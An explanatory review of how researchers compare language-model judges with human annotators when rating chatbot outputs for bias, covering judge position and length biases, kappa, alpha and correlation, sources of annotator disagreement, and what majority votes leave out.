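# How human and language-model judgments of bias compare, in aggregate and person by person

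## How bias is judged and how agreement is measured

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes produce text that stereotypes a group, treats users differently because of who they are, or leans towards one political side. Measuring how often this happens involves checking far more text than people can read, so researchers often have another language model, called an LLM judge, rate or label each output for bias. To see whether the judge can be trusted, they ask people, called annotators or raters, to rate a sample of the same outputs, and then compare the results.

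In *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (Staab, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2026), the judge and annotators assess counterfactual pairs, which are two chatbot responses to requests that differ only in the user's group. In one example, a male or female co-founder is about to negotiate ownership shares with two other founders and asks for a short email proposing a fair split. Grok-4, a model from xAI, drafted an email for the man that gave him 40% and final authority on key matters. Its draft for the woman proposed 33% for each founder and emphasized team building and collaboration.

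Readers will disagree about whether the difference between the two emails shows bias. One will see a woman who came away with less money and less power. Another will point out that the request asked for a fair split, that equal thirds are fair, and that the man got the worse draft. A third may suspect luck, because a chatbot rarely gives the same answer twice. The emails alone don't settle the question. In practice, the annotators and the judge decide, and their answers depend a good deal on what the researchers ask them.

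### What the judge has to rate

For a counterfactual pair, the usual question is whether the difference between the responses amounts to a stereotype. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, an OpenAI study, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) generated responses to the same requests under different user names. Their judge, GPT-4o, received the request and both responses and chose one of three answers: giving Response 1 to a woman and Response 2 to a man would be a harmful stereotype, the reverse would be, or neither would.

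A pair of responses can look biased by chance. If a chatbot suggests education projects half the time and engineering projects half the time, whatever the user's name, a quarter of random pairs will show a woman with education and a man with engineering, which looks like a stereotype. Another quarter will show the reverse. Eloundou and colleagues therefore subtract the rate of reversed stereotypes from the rate of ordinary ones, which leaves zero when the name makes no difference. To account for chance, Staab and colleagues collect three answers for each version of a request and show the judge all of them together. Their judge scores the strength of the bias from 1 to 5. It gives separate scores for whether the question itself called for different answers, whether the responses openly discussed the bias, and whether the difference came from a refusal. They found that without careful instructions,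 judges tended to mistake a response that mentions a stereotype for one that applies it.

Other studies have the judge score one response on its own. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, used four yes/no flags for answers about US policy disputes. A response gets a flag if it treats one position as the only defensible one, if it uses loaded contrasts or hedges only one side, if it leaves out one side's facts, or if it moralises beyond the evidence. This method suits lopsided writing, but it cannot catch unequal treatment, because the email proposing equal thirds looks unbiased until it is compared with the other email.

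The same judges also placed each response on a political scale from -10 (extreme left) to +10 (extreme right). This score measures political slant, a lean towards one party or ideology, but not whether the lean is a fault. Fu and colleagues found that when the chatbots learned only a user's political identity, their answers moved clearly along the scale, while the flags rose more modestly.

### The judge's own bias

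In this literature, "bias" can also mean a judge's habits that are unrelated to whether an output is unfair. The best-known is position bias, a tendency to pick an answer because it comes first, or because it comes second. Most measurements of position bias come from judges that compare answers for general quality, but they matter here because studies of unfair outputs use the same side-by-side format.

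To test a judge for position bias, researchers swap the two answers and ask again. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, the models picked the first slot in both orders in 15.0% of comparisons and the second slot in both orders in 4.2%. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports the opposite preference in Claude Haiku 4.5. Order affected that model's verdict in 908 comparisons of summaries, and the model chose the second slot both times in 794 of them and the first slot both times in one.

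Estimates of position bias vary widely. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five judges pairs of identical answers and found a net preference for either position of at most 0.04, where 1 means always choosing the same position. Yet in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), swapping two summaries flipped the verdict in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge. Much of the gap is probably due to the set-ups, because Soumik's judges could declare a tie, the obvious verdict on identical texts, while the judges of the summaries had to choose. Position bias also varies by model. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured it in 21 judges and found values from 0.002 to 0.192, with the lowest among frontier and reasoning models. A figure from one study is therefore a poor guide to the next, so a judge that compares two responses should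 be tested with them in both orders.

Language-model judges also tend to favor longer answers and formatted text. In *PRIMEAPE*, they chose the longer answer in 64.9% of comparisons, while people did so in 60.2%. Soumik found that four of five judges strongly preferred formatted text to plain prose, even when the content was the same. On a small subsample, those four preferred the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, compared with 57% for two annotators.

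Position bias has a simple remedy. Eloundou and colleagues, whose judge also strongly favoured one answer slot, ran every pair in both orders and kept the lower of the two probabilities for each verdict. Swapping the order does not correct a judge's bias about the subject itself. When they initially showed the judge which group had received which response, it classified nearly any difference as a harmful stereotype. It often gave the same verdict after they exchanged the group labels, contradicting its first one. Hiding the groups reduced the problem.

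*Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of how chatbots treat countries in international conflicts, addresses a similar concern, that its judge might favour certain countries. Its researchers masked the country names, which changed the scores only slightly. They also rescored everything with a judge from another model family and compared the main judge with human annotators. Staab and colleagues also tried a second judge and found small differences in both directions. A second judge can rule out a quirk of one model but not a bias that both models share, so the comparison with people is the most important check.

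### From instructions to a comparison

For that comparison, the judge and the annotators should ideally get the same instructions. Eloundou and colleagues asked crowd workers almost the same three-way question as the judge. In other studies the tasks differed more. The answers in the benchmark by Staab and colleagues often ran to more than 300 words, so their annotators rated summaries of about six bullet points, written by another model, while the judge had rated the full answers. Piot, Otero and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Evaluate What They Cannot Annotate?*, studied hate speech, a related task. Annotators for one of their datasets had chosen between "normal", "offensive" and "hate speech", but the judges had to answer True or False and were given no definition. Some of the disagreement in such studies may come from differences in what judges and annotators were given, rather than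 in how they viewed the content.

An individual rating is the label or score that one annotator gives one item, and the number of ratings per item differs widely between studies. Eloundou and colleagues collected 40 ratings per pair from a pool of annotators in 48 countries, with half the raters from each of the two groups being compared. Staab and colleagues planned for three ratings per item but excluded 28 of their 75 participants. Of these, 26 failed an attention check that showed two identical summaries, which they should have scored as no different, and two gave nearly constant scores. With 47 participants left, 93 of the 352 rated items had only one rating.

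Researchers then usually combine the individual ratings into one aggregated label per item. With yes/no labels they mostly take a majority vote, as Piot and colleagues did with three annotators per post. With scores they can take the mean, the median or the maximum, and the choice affects the result. For example, if three people rate a response 1, 2 and 5 for bias, the median is 2, the mean is about 2.7 because the 5 pulls it up, and the maximum is 5, which shows that at least one person saw serious bias. A majority vote would give no result because all three ratings differ. Staab and colleagues compared their judge's scores with the median, the mean and the maximum.

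In one example from the OpenAI study, a user asked for a joke about falling oil demand. The chatbot compared oil demand to a desire for a designer handbag when the user was named Kimberly and for a sports car when the user was named Robert. Each rating counts as 1 for a harmful stereotype, -1 for a reversed one and 0 for neither, and the annotators' average was 0.78. For example, 31 of the 40 annotators seeing a stereotype and nine seeing none would produce that average. A majority vote would have recorded a stereotype and hidden the disagreement.

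Researchers also have to convert the judge's output into a number. Eloundou and colleagues used the probability their judge assigned to each of the three letters, rather than just the letter it produced, to get a score between -1 and 1. The handbag joke scored 1.00. Fu and colleagues ran three judges and combined their ratings much as one would combine people's, using the mean for the political scale and a majority vote for the flags. The final comparison is often between two summaries.

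### Percent agreement and kappa

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same answer. The result can depend heavily on how close two answers must be to count as the same. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) examines a different question, how far chatbots endorse limits on human rights. Two annotators and a judge rated 100 responses from 1 to 5. The annotators gave exactly the same score to 56% of the responses and came within one point of each other on 95%. The judge matched one annotator exactly on 80% and the other on 62%.

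Percent agreement also ignores chance. Two people who label at random will still agree some of the time, and if both nearly always give the same label they will agree nearly all the time. Cohen's kappa, a measure for two raters, corrects for this:

kappa = (P - C) / (1 - C)

P is the observed share of agreement. C is the share expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance.

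Take 100 responses. A person flags 10 as biased, a judge flags 10, and they have 5 in common.

| | Judge flags | Judge does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person flags** | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| **Person does not flag** | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| **Total** | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 5 + 85 = 90 responses, so P is 0.90. If each had independently flagged a tenth of the responses, both would flag 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% and both would pass 0.90 × 0.90 = 81%. C is therefore 0.82, and kappa is (0.90 - 0.82) / (1 - 0.82) = 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44.

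The 90% agreement overstates how well the judge detects bias, because 85 of the 90 agreements are responses that neither the judge nor the person flagged. The judge missed half of the responses the person flagged, and the person rejected half of the judge's flags. A judge that never flagged anything would also agree with this person on 90% of responses, but its kappa would be 0. The same 90% would be much more informative if bias were common. If the judge and the person each flagged 50 of the 100 responses, with 45 in common, they would still agree on 90%, but chance would account for only 50% and kappa would rise to 0.80.

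Real outputs can be far more unevenly split than this example. Eloundou and colleagues detected harmful gender stereotypes in fewer than one in a thousand pairs from random chats. At that rate, a judge that answered "no stereotype" every time would agree with the reference on more than 99.9% of pairs.

The annotators in the human-rights study agreed exactly on only 56% of responses, yet their kappa was 0.43, almost the same as in the worked example. Their ratings were spread over a five-point scale, so they would agree much less often by chance, about 23% of the time if the researchers used the standard formula.

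When bias is rare, a few items can change kappa a lot. If the person and the judge had shared seven flags instead of five, kappa would have been 0.67, and with three it would have been 0.22. In its basic form, kappa also ignores the size of a disagreement, so a 4 against a 5 counts as much as a 1 against a 5. Kappa is also symmetrical, so a low value doesn't show which of the two raters is wrong, or whether either is.

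### Alpha and correlation

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. In the worked example it is 0.45, practically the same as kappa. Its advantage is that it works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, and can weight disagreements by size. With squared distances, a gap of four points counts sixteen times as much as a gap of one. Piot and colleagues object that chance-corrected measures, including alpha, give every disagreement equal weight and assume a single correct answer. The objection about weights applies better to basic kappa than to alpha with a built-in distance. However, alpha does not show who disagrees with whom, so one careless rater can produce the same value as two groups with consistently different views.

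Many studies report a correlation for numerical scores. Pearson's r is the covariance of two sets of scores divided by the product of their standard deviations. It runs from -1 to 1 and shows how closely the scores follow a straight line when plotted against each other. Adding a constant to one set of scores, or multiplying the set by a positive number, leaves r unchanged. If people rate three responses 1, 2 and 3 and the judge rates them 3, 4 and 5, r is 1 even though they disagree on every score. Staab and colleagues found a milder mismatch. Their annotators gave higher scores than the judge at the low end and somewhat lower ones at the high end, a difference that barely affects a correlation.

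Eloundou and colleagues still had a good reason to use Pearson's r. The obvious alternative was to count how often the judge's and people's scores had the same sign, but many of their pairs scored close to zero, where the sign means very little.

Spearman's correlation applies the same calculation to ranks. It measures how closely two raters agree on the order of the items, ignoring the distances between them. Fu and colleagues used it to compare their three judges. Every pair of judges had a correlation of at least 0.91 on where the chatbots' responses stood before the chatbots had any user information. The pairs agreed less on how far the responses moved once the user had disclosed both an identity and an opinion, with correlations from 0.38 to 0.76.

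Both correlations also depend on which items the researchers picked. Eloundou and colleagues chose about 50 pairs for each comparison to cover the whole range of judge scores, because a random sample would have consisted almost entirely of pairs scored near zero. Staab and colleagues likewise gave extra weight to items that their judge had scored high. This is sensible, because testing a judge of bias requires some biased material, but it also makes a high correlation easier to reach, because a blatant stereotype is easy to tell from a harmless difference. The same judge could do noticeably worse on borderline cases alone.

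## Why people disagree about whether an output is biased

Researchers can tell from an alpha of 0.24 that their annotators disagree a lot, but not why. For example, the two co-founder emails proposed a larger share for the man than for the woman. If one annotator calls the pair biased and another does not, there are at least four possible causes. The second annotator may have skimmed the emails and missed the percentages. The instructions may have been unclear, so that one annotator looked for any difference and the other only for a harmful one. The text may be ambiguous, since a "fair split" can mean equal shares or shares in proportion to each founder's work. Or both annotators may have read carefully and understood the same thing, but differ on what counts as bias.

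Researchers can drop careless raters and rewrite unclear instructions, but neither step removes sincere differences of opinion. When two attentive people sincerely disagree, a judge that sides with one of them is not necessarily wrong. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022), a position paper, uses the term "human label variation" for disagreement due to subjectivity or several plausible answers, and argues that researchers should keep it as information.

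Most of the evidence on these causes comes from ratings of toxic language, hate speech, and unsafe chatbot conversations or images. Some comes from tasks unrelated to bias, so the numbers from those tasks are at best a rough guide to disagreement about bias.

### Inattention

The usual test is an item with a known answer, such as the pair of identical summaries that Staab and colleagues used. Researchers can also look at how people behave during the task. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 people in the United States rate the same 350 conversations, in which users had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. The median time per conversation was two minutes, and the researchers counted how often each person took less than half, a third or a quarter of that. They removed 19 people for low-quality work, including some who rushed and some who gave every conversation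 the same label.

These filters catch blatant carelessness, but they can also remove sincere raters. Someone who thinks chatbot conversations are almost never unsafe might well give them all the same label. Disagreement remained high among the 104 people who were left. Aroyo and colleagues say they still need better ways to distinguish sincere beliefs from rater error, poor task design and low-quality items.

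Having the same person rate the same items again is a more informative test, but few studies do it. If people often contradict their own earlier labels, some of their disagreement with others can't come from settled views. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) had annotators identify techniques of social influence in the same texts before and after a long round of annotation. Their agreement with their own earlier labels averaged an alpha of 0.442, while agreement between annotators was 0.319 before the round and 0.327 after it. Experts were more consistent with themselves (0.514) than non-experts (0.394).

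Annotators agreed with their own earlier judgments more than with each other's, which suggests that their standards differed somewhat. But their own judgments changed enough between the two rounds that they would have disagreed a good deal even with a shared standard. Inattention could explain some of these changes, but annotators may also have learned something between rounds.

In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), three annotators scored how subjective texts were, and on a subset of 250 texts their scores barely correlated. When two of them scored the subset again, their new scores correlated at 0.678 with each other, but only at 0.579 and 0.419 with their own first scores. Their first-round disagreement was therefore mostly not due to a fixed difference in standards.

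Researchers can also repeat an entire data collection, as *Collect, Measure, Repeat* (2023) did for several tasks. In one task, the same answer option had lower agreement than the other two in every repetition. Random carelessness would not consistently affect the same option, so the cause was probably the option itself or the material. Overall agreement on that task also differed by 0.21 between two of the repetitions, which is a reason to be cautious about relying on a single agreement score.

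### Unclear instructions

If unclear instructions cause disagreement, better ones should reduce it. In *BIASTRACE*, Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) studied the step-by-step reasoning that language models write before answering questions designed to test for stereotypes. Two of the authors labelled 12 of these reasoning traces for a list of behaviours. One label, "Bias Acknowledgement", applies when a model writes that its reasoning might be biased or might rely on a stereotype. The annotators' kappa on this label was 0.25. After they refined the instructions, descriptions and examples and labelled the same 12 traces again, kappa rose to 1.00.

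Twelve traces is a very small sample. If each annotator had applied the label to four traces, with two in common, they would have disagreed on four of the 12 and kappa would have been 0.25. The jump to 1.00 may therefore mean that they resolved about four disagreements.

For this label, the new guidelines seem more likely to have removed confusion than to have imposed one view. Whether a text mentions the risk of bias is mostly a question about what the text says, and two people can agree on which phrases count without either giving up a conviction. "Group Assumption" is closer to a judgement of bias, because the annotator has to decide whether a claim about a social group lacks justification. The two authors' agreement on that label started at 0.80, so there was little confusion to remove.

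The definition of "overthinking" includes returning to the same answer options more than three times, a threshold the researchers chose to make labelling more consistent. An annotator who thinks two returns are already excessive can apply the rule without agreeing with it. That causes no problem for overthinking, but a similar rule about what makes a stereotype harmful would hide a real dispute.

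The pilot doesn't show whether clearer wording produced the perfect agreement, because the same two people refined the guidelines and then rescored traces they had already seen. Memory, or one author persuading the other, would have the same effect. Ramineni and colleagues then labelled 100 traces independently and report strong agreement. This is better evidence that the guidelines worked, though only for the two people who had developed them. Their LLM judge, which had the definitions and detailed examples, reached a kappa of only 0.46 with the human labels on Bias Acknowledgement. The written guidelines may have left out something the two authors had come to share, or the model may just have been bad at this label.

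A cleaner test would be to give the old guidelines to one group of newcomers and the new guidelines to another, have both groups label new traces, and also ask everyone for their own opinion. If the labels converged but the opinions still differed, the guidelines would have led people to apply a view they didn't all share.

### Ambiguous text

Two annotators can follow the same clear instructions and still read a text differently. Much of the research on such disagreement uses natural language inference, where people decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

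Letting people choose more than one answer is one way to look for ambiguity. Annotators in *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) had this option, but they picked a single label in 83% of responses. Most of the variation was therefore between people who each gave a clear answer, rather than within people who felt torn. The texts may still have been ambiguous, because a reader who notices only one meaning of a sentence will not feel torn, even if another reader notices only a different meaning.

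Asking annotators for their reasons can reveal differences in how they understood a text. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) analysed annotators' explanations for their labels. In about 13% of the data, annotators who had chosen the same label had understood the text differently, so even agreement can hide ambiguity. The reasons also differed from what experts had supposed. When the researchers sorted them into categories that linguists had earlier used to explain disagreement, the two sets of categories matched with an alpha of only 0.30.

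For the co-founder emails, the annotators' explanations would quickly show whether they had read "fair" in two different ways. Researchers could then reword the request to say "equal" or "in proportion to work" and see whether the disagreement disappears.

The spread of labels alone can't show whether a text is ambiguous. In *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025) measured disagreement on each text with label entropy, which is 0 when everyone chooses the same label and highest when people are evenly split among the labels. They point out that high entropy can mean that a text is hard to classify or that people legitimately hold different views.

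### Differences in what people count as bias

If people have different standards, their beliefs or backgrounds should predict how their ratings differ, and the differences should persist across items and samples. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) ran one of the clearest tests in *Annotators with Attitudes*. They asked 641 people in the United States to rate how offensive and how racist they found 15 social media posts. Five posts were anti-Black, five were in African American English but neither vulgar nor anti-Black, and five contained swearwords but no slurs. The researchers did not define racism, because they wanted people's own perceptions. Participants then answered questions about their beliefs, and the study included three attention checks.

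For the anti-Black posts, beliefs predicted ratings well. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs, which covers denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities, gave lower racism ratings (r = -0.574). Conservatives also gave lower ratings (r = -0.441), while people who thought hate speech does serious harm gave higher ones (r = 0.528). Demographic differences were smaller. Black participants rated the posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness on average and white participants 3.59, and their racism ratings did not differ significantly.

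Conservatives rated the posts with swearwords as more offensive than liberals did (r = 0.171), and people with traditional values also rated them as more offensive (r = 0.252). A different idea of what is offensive would explain this pattern, but carelessness or general leniency would not.

The correlation of -0.574 needs careful interpretation, though. It means that racist beliefs account for about a third of the variation in people's average ratings of five hand-picked posts, and averaging removes much of the randomness in individual ratings. The scale and the posts also overlap in content. One post dismisses anti-Black racism as no big deal, and a person who believes that is unlikely to find the post racist. In a second study, 173 people rated a more typical collection of 571 posts, with six ratings per post. Sap and colleagues again found that people with more racist beliefs rated anti-Black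 posts as less racist, but the association was weaker.

Aroyo and colleagues had every person rate all 350 conversations, so differences between groups can't come from one group getting worse conversations. For each conversation, people answered 16 questions about safety, some of them about "unfair bias", which the instructions described as inciting hatred against a person or group. A "yes" to any question counted as a verdict of "unsafe". Just over 60% of the verdicts were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

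Safety experts had also labelled the conversations, and they disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of them. The expert said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe" on 30%, and the reverse happened on only 4%. Carelessness is unlikely to explain this gap, because a few careless people can hardly sway a majority of about a hundred, and random errors would be less one-sided. The experts may have had stricter standards, but they may also have understood the questions differently, since they write rating guidelines for a living.

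Racial and ethnic groups also differed in how much their members agreed with each other, but the ranking depended on the measure. Latine raters had the highest chance-corrected agreement, while White raters had the largest share choosing the most popular answer.

A more recent study, *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025), covers bias more directly. The researchers showed 1,000 AI-generated images, with their prompts, to 637 people. They had classed 450 images as possible cases of bias and the rest as explicit or violent. They recruited similar numbers of people from 30 groups, each a combination of gender, age group and ethnicity, and used attention checks to exclude poor raters from the main results. Agreement was low, at 0.24, partly because the researchers had deliberately chosen images on which earlier raters disagreed.

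When people rated how harmful they personally found an image, the probability that a Black rater would give a higher score than a white rater was 0.57, where 0.50 would mean no difference. The probability was 0.55 for women compared with men, and 0.503 for the youngest group compared with the oldest. These gaps are real but small, and knowing two raters' groups barely helps to predict which of them will give the higher score. When people rated how harmful others would find the image, the first two gaps shrank to 0.53 and 0.52. Raters who are just asked "Is this harmful?" can answer for themselves or for others, and some of their disagreement will come from that choice.

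Rastogi and colleagues also divided each group's internal agreement by its agreement with outsiders. A ratio of 1 means that people agree with their own group as much as with outsiders. The ratio was 1.04 for women, 1.12 for Black raters and 1.39 for the youngest Black raters, the highest of any group. If the youngest Black raters' agreement with outsiders were 0.24, a ratio of 1.39 would put their agreement with each other at about 0.33, which is still far from consensus.

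Small differences between groups can still change whether an image is judged safe. When the researchers repeatedly drew five ratings from one group and five from everyone else, panels of South Asian, Latinx or Black raters typically flagged 24 to 28 images, out of 450 bias images, that the other panel rated safe.

### How much group membership explains

A difference between groups can also come from which individuals a study happened to recruit. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023) collected 13,036 ratings from 262 people on the offensiveness of 1,500 Reddit comments, and found significant differences by race and age. Its analysis accounted for differences in offensiveness between comments, but not for some people rating more strictly than others. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) reran the analysis in *Who and What?* with a separate baseline for each person, and none of the demographic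 effects remained significant.

The reanalysis hardly changed the estimated differences. Black annotators still rated comments about 0.19 points higher than the comparison group on the five-point scale, but the standard error rose from 0.04 to 0.16. Each person had contributed about 50 ratings, so one unusually strict person could count as 50 pieces of evidence about a group. The reanalysis shows that 262 people are too few to distinguish a difference of this size from chance, though it doesn't prove that the groups are the same. The main result of Sap and colleagues avoids this problem because it uses one average per person for each kind of post.

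To check whether effects persist in new samples, Maurer and colleagues also split the 4,309 annotators of another dataset, on toxic comments, into two halves with similar backgrounds and analysed each half separately. Only about half the effects appeared in both. Many of the effects they found depended on the text as well as the person. In the Reddit data, for example, hateful words affected older annotators' ratings more than younger annotators' ratings.

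Even a reliable group difference may explain little of the overall disagreement. Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, estimated how much of the variation in individual ratings comes from annotators' recorded traits and how much from the texts. The traits were mostly demographic, but some datasets also recorded attitudes or behavior. Across ten datasets, traits explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variation. The table shows four of these datasets, with the last two columns calculated from the published figures.

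| What people rated | Annotator traits | Text | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social bias in online posts | 3.1% | 72.7% | 24.2% |
| Toxicity of tweets, data from Sap and colleagues | 4.5% | 56.6% | 38.9% |
| Offensiveness of Reddit comments | 2.9% | 29.0% | 68.1% |
| Toxicity of comments from three platforms | 10.6% | 24.3% | 65.1% |

The fairer comparison leaves out differences between texts, because they are not disagreement between people. In the social-bias data, people's recorded traits then account for 3.1 of the remaining 27.3 points, or about 11%. The other 89% is variation among people with the same recorded traits, or inconsistency within one person. For the Reddit comments, traits account for only about 4%.

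The 4.5% for the tweets seems low given the strong correlations that Sap and colleagues found. This is partly because it describes single ratings, which are much noisier than averages. Hu and Collier's model also gives each trait a single effect across all texts, so if conservatives rate anti-Black posts lower and vulgar posts higher, the two effects partly cancel out. The figures are therefore closer to a minimum than to a full measure of how much beliefs affect ratings. Traits can explain far more when answers divide closely along group lines. In a survey of American voters, demographics, attitudes and behavior together explained 72% of the variation in presidential votes.

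Groups can also differ greatly in their judgments even when demographics explain little of the overall variation. In *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025), the odds that a Black annotator would label a tweet sexist were 5.5 times those for a white annotator. If a white annotator had a 50% chance of labeling a tweet sexist, a Black annotator would have about an 85% chance. Yet differences between the tweets accounted for 92% of the variation, and the other 8% included both the effect of demographics and everything the model left unexplained. Gender and age made no significant difference, even though the subject was sexism.

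A person's demographic group is a poor predictor of their ratings. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) added demographic information to models that predict individual annotators' toxicity labels, and the predictions did not improve significantly. The same limit applies to persona prompting, in which researchers give an LLM judge an annotator's demographics and ask it to answer as that person would.

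The remaining disagreement comes partly from unmeasured beliefs and experiences that demographics don't capture, and partly from misread instructions, ambiguous posts and lapses of attention. To separate a person's lasting standards from day-to-day variation, researchers would need the same people to rate the same outputs for bias at least twice.

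## What majority votes and averages leave out

Researchers combine ratings because people make mistakes. Suppose that every response either is or isn't biased, and that five annotators each give the right answer 70% of the time, independently of one another. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are right:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.17 = 0.84

A majority vote of five mediocre annotators gets 84% of the labels right, and a vote of 25 would get about 98% right. Researchers therefore use majority votes even on contested material. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a benchmark of harmful posts about US elections, takes the majority label from three annotators as the correct one for each post. It cites earlier work in which majority votes gave good labels as long as the annotators were reasonably reliable.

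The calculation assumes that the annotators' errors are independent and that there is a right answer. If all five annotators made the same mistakes, their majority would be right only 70% of the time, no better than one person. Suppose nobody makes mistakes but people differ in what they count as bias, so that 70% of the annotator pool would always call the two co-founder emails biased and 30% never would. The majority of a random panel of five would still say "biased" 84% of the time, but that would be the chance of reproducing the more common opinion in the pool. Increasing the panel to 25 would raise that chance to about 98% without making the opinion correct.

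Disagreement about bias comes from both careless mistakes and settled views. A majority vote discards both, and the resulting label doesn't show whether an outvoted judgment was a mistake or a settled view.

### Two small examples

Four people rate two responses for bias on a scale from 1 to 5. The first response gets 3, 3, 3 and 3, and the second gets 1, 1, 5 and 5. Both have a mean and median of 3, but the raters see moderate bias only in the first. A judge that gives both responses a 3 matches both averages, even though its score for the second is two points away from every rater's score.

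The spread of the ratings shows how much annotators disagreed about a response, but not who disagreed. Suppose five annotators check ten responses for bias. Four of them flag nothing and the fifth flags six. The majority label is "not biased" for all ten, so a judge that never flags anything scores 100% against the majority but agrees with the fifth annotator on only 40% of the responses. Its average agreement with the five annotators is still 88%, high enough that a reader who saw only the average could miss the disagreement with the fifth.

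If the six flags had instead come from several annotators, still with one flag per response, each response would have the same label distribution. Flags from several people might well be slips, but six from one person suggest either a different standard or carelessness. Researchers can investigate this only if they know which ratings came from the same person.

Language models generally agree more with the majority label than with the individual people whose ratings produced it. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports this for texts with three human coders. The gap arises partly because combining ratings removes noise. A model can therefore score high against the majority label and still agree much less with individual people.

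### Scoring against individuals

Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, estimated how much this matters in existing datasets, none of them about bias in chatbots. They wanted to set aside slips and keep settled views. They define an annotator's primary label as the one that person would give most often if they labelled the same item many times. To estimate how often people depart from it, they used items that the same person had labelled twice. If someone departs from their primary label with probability p, two of their answers to a yes/no question will differ with probability

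r = 2p(1 - p)

because one answer has to be the primary label and the other has to be a departure. Researchers can observe r and solve for p. For one group of disputed comments, annotators contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, which makes p about 0.18. Random slips make a split look more even than it is, so the method sharpens it. If six of ten annotators called a comment in that group toxic, the estimated primary labels favour "toxic" by nearly two to one.

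Gordon and colleagues applied this to 1.8 million online comments that annotators had labelled toxic or not toxic. A hypothetical classifier that always predicts the majority label would have a ROC AUC of 1 by the usual standard, but its score fell to 0.73 when they compared it with individual primary labels. (ROC AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random toxic item above a random non-toxic one, so guessing would give 0.5.) A real classifier's score fell from 0.973 to 0.726.

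The imaginary classifier's recall was only 0.494, meaning that about half of the individual "toxic" judgments were about comments the majority had called non-toxic, even after the correction for slips. Toxic comments were the minority in this dataset, so the people who were outvoted were often those who had called a comment toxic. The same could easily happen with bias, which is also rare in most samples of chatbot output.

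A majority vote is a sensible way to label things when most people agree, but how much it leaves out varies a lot by task. The always-majority classifier matched 99.7% of primary labels for the meaning of a word in a sentence, 91.1% for objects in photographs, 79.5% for adult content on web pages and 62.6% for the credibility of news articles.

These figures depend on the estimate of how often people make labelling errors. A second method, which predicts each person's labels from the patterns across annotators, gave a ROC AUC of 0.81 for the comments instead of 0.73. When Gordon and colleagues checked the correction on 577 comments that at least one person had labelled three or more times, it closed only about a quarter of the accuracy gap between the raw labels and people's usual answers, so some of what they count as genuine disagreement may still be error.

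A model couldn't learn to predict minority labels if they were all random slips. In *Dealing with Disagreements*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) trained a model on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which 18 annotators had labelled for hate speech, with at least three labels for nearly every post. The model had shared layers for reading a post and a separate output for each annotator. A vote among the 18 outputs predicted the majority label with an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 59.49 out of 100, compared with 57.32 for the same kind of model trained directly on majority labels.

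One suggested explanation for the improvement is that majority labels are inconsistent. Two posts may contain the same slur, but if different people rate them, one majority may call its post hateful and the other may not. Training a model on each annotator's labels separately avoids this contradiction, but it also gives the model all 86,529 individual labels instead of one per post, and that alone may account for some of the improvement.

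Their results on emotions in Reddit comments were mixed. With all 82 annotators, separate outputs did better on two of six emotions and worse on four. With only the 53 who had more than 1,000 labels each, separate outputs did better on four and worse on two, though the ranges largely overlapped. Separate outputs were more consistently useful for predicting where people would disagree. In almost every test, the spread of the predicted labels matched real disagreement better than standard measures of a model's uncertainty.

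*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) grouped annotators who tended to agree and modelled each group, so it needed fewer separate outputs than modelling every annotator. The group models outperformed both majority labels and one model per annotator, which suggests that several people often share the views that a majority vote removes.

### Who loses the vote

A small group can lose nearly every vote even if its members agree completely. If a group makes up 10% of the annotator pool and researchers draw five people at random for each item, 59% of the panels will have no member of the group, and fewer than 1% will have the three or more needed for a majority. This matters most when a text is about that group.

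Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, argue that members of the group a text targets are usually well placed to judge it, because it would harm them and they know that harm from experience. Their model predicts how offensive individual annotators would rate a text, from 0 (not at all) to 4. A second model predicts which group the text targets, so that the researchers can look up the predicted ratings of that group's members.

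| What the model predicts | Error from text alone | Error with annotator information |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator's rating | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| Average rating of a text | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Variance among a text's annotators | 1.16 | 0.78 |
| Average rating by members of the target group | 0.76 | 0.59 |

The annotator information consisted of demographics and answers to a short survey about online content. Adding it reduced the prediction error by 22% for individual ratings, 33% for variance and 22% for the target group's average. It also helped to predict the average of all of a text's ratings, though by less (second row). Most texts had five ratings, so even this average depends on which five people a study assigns.

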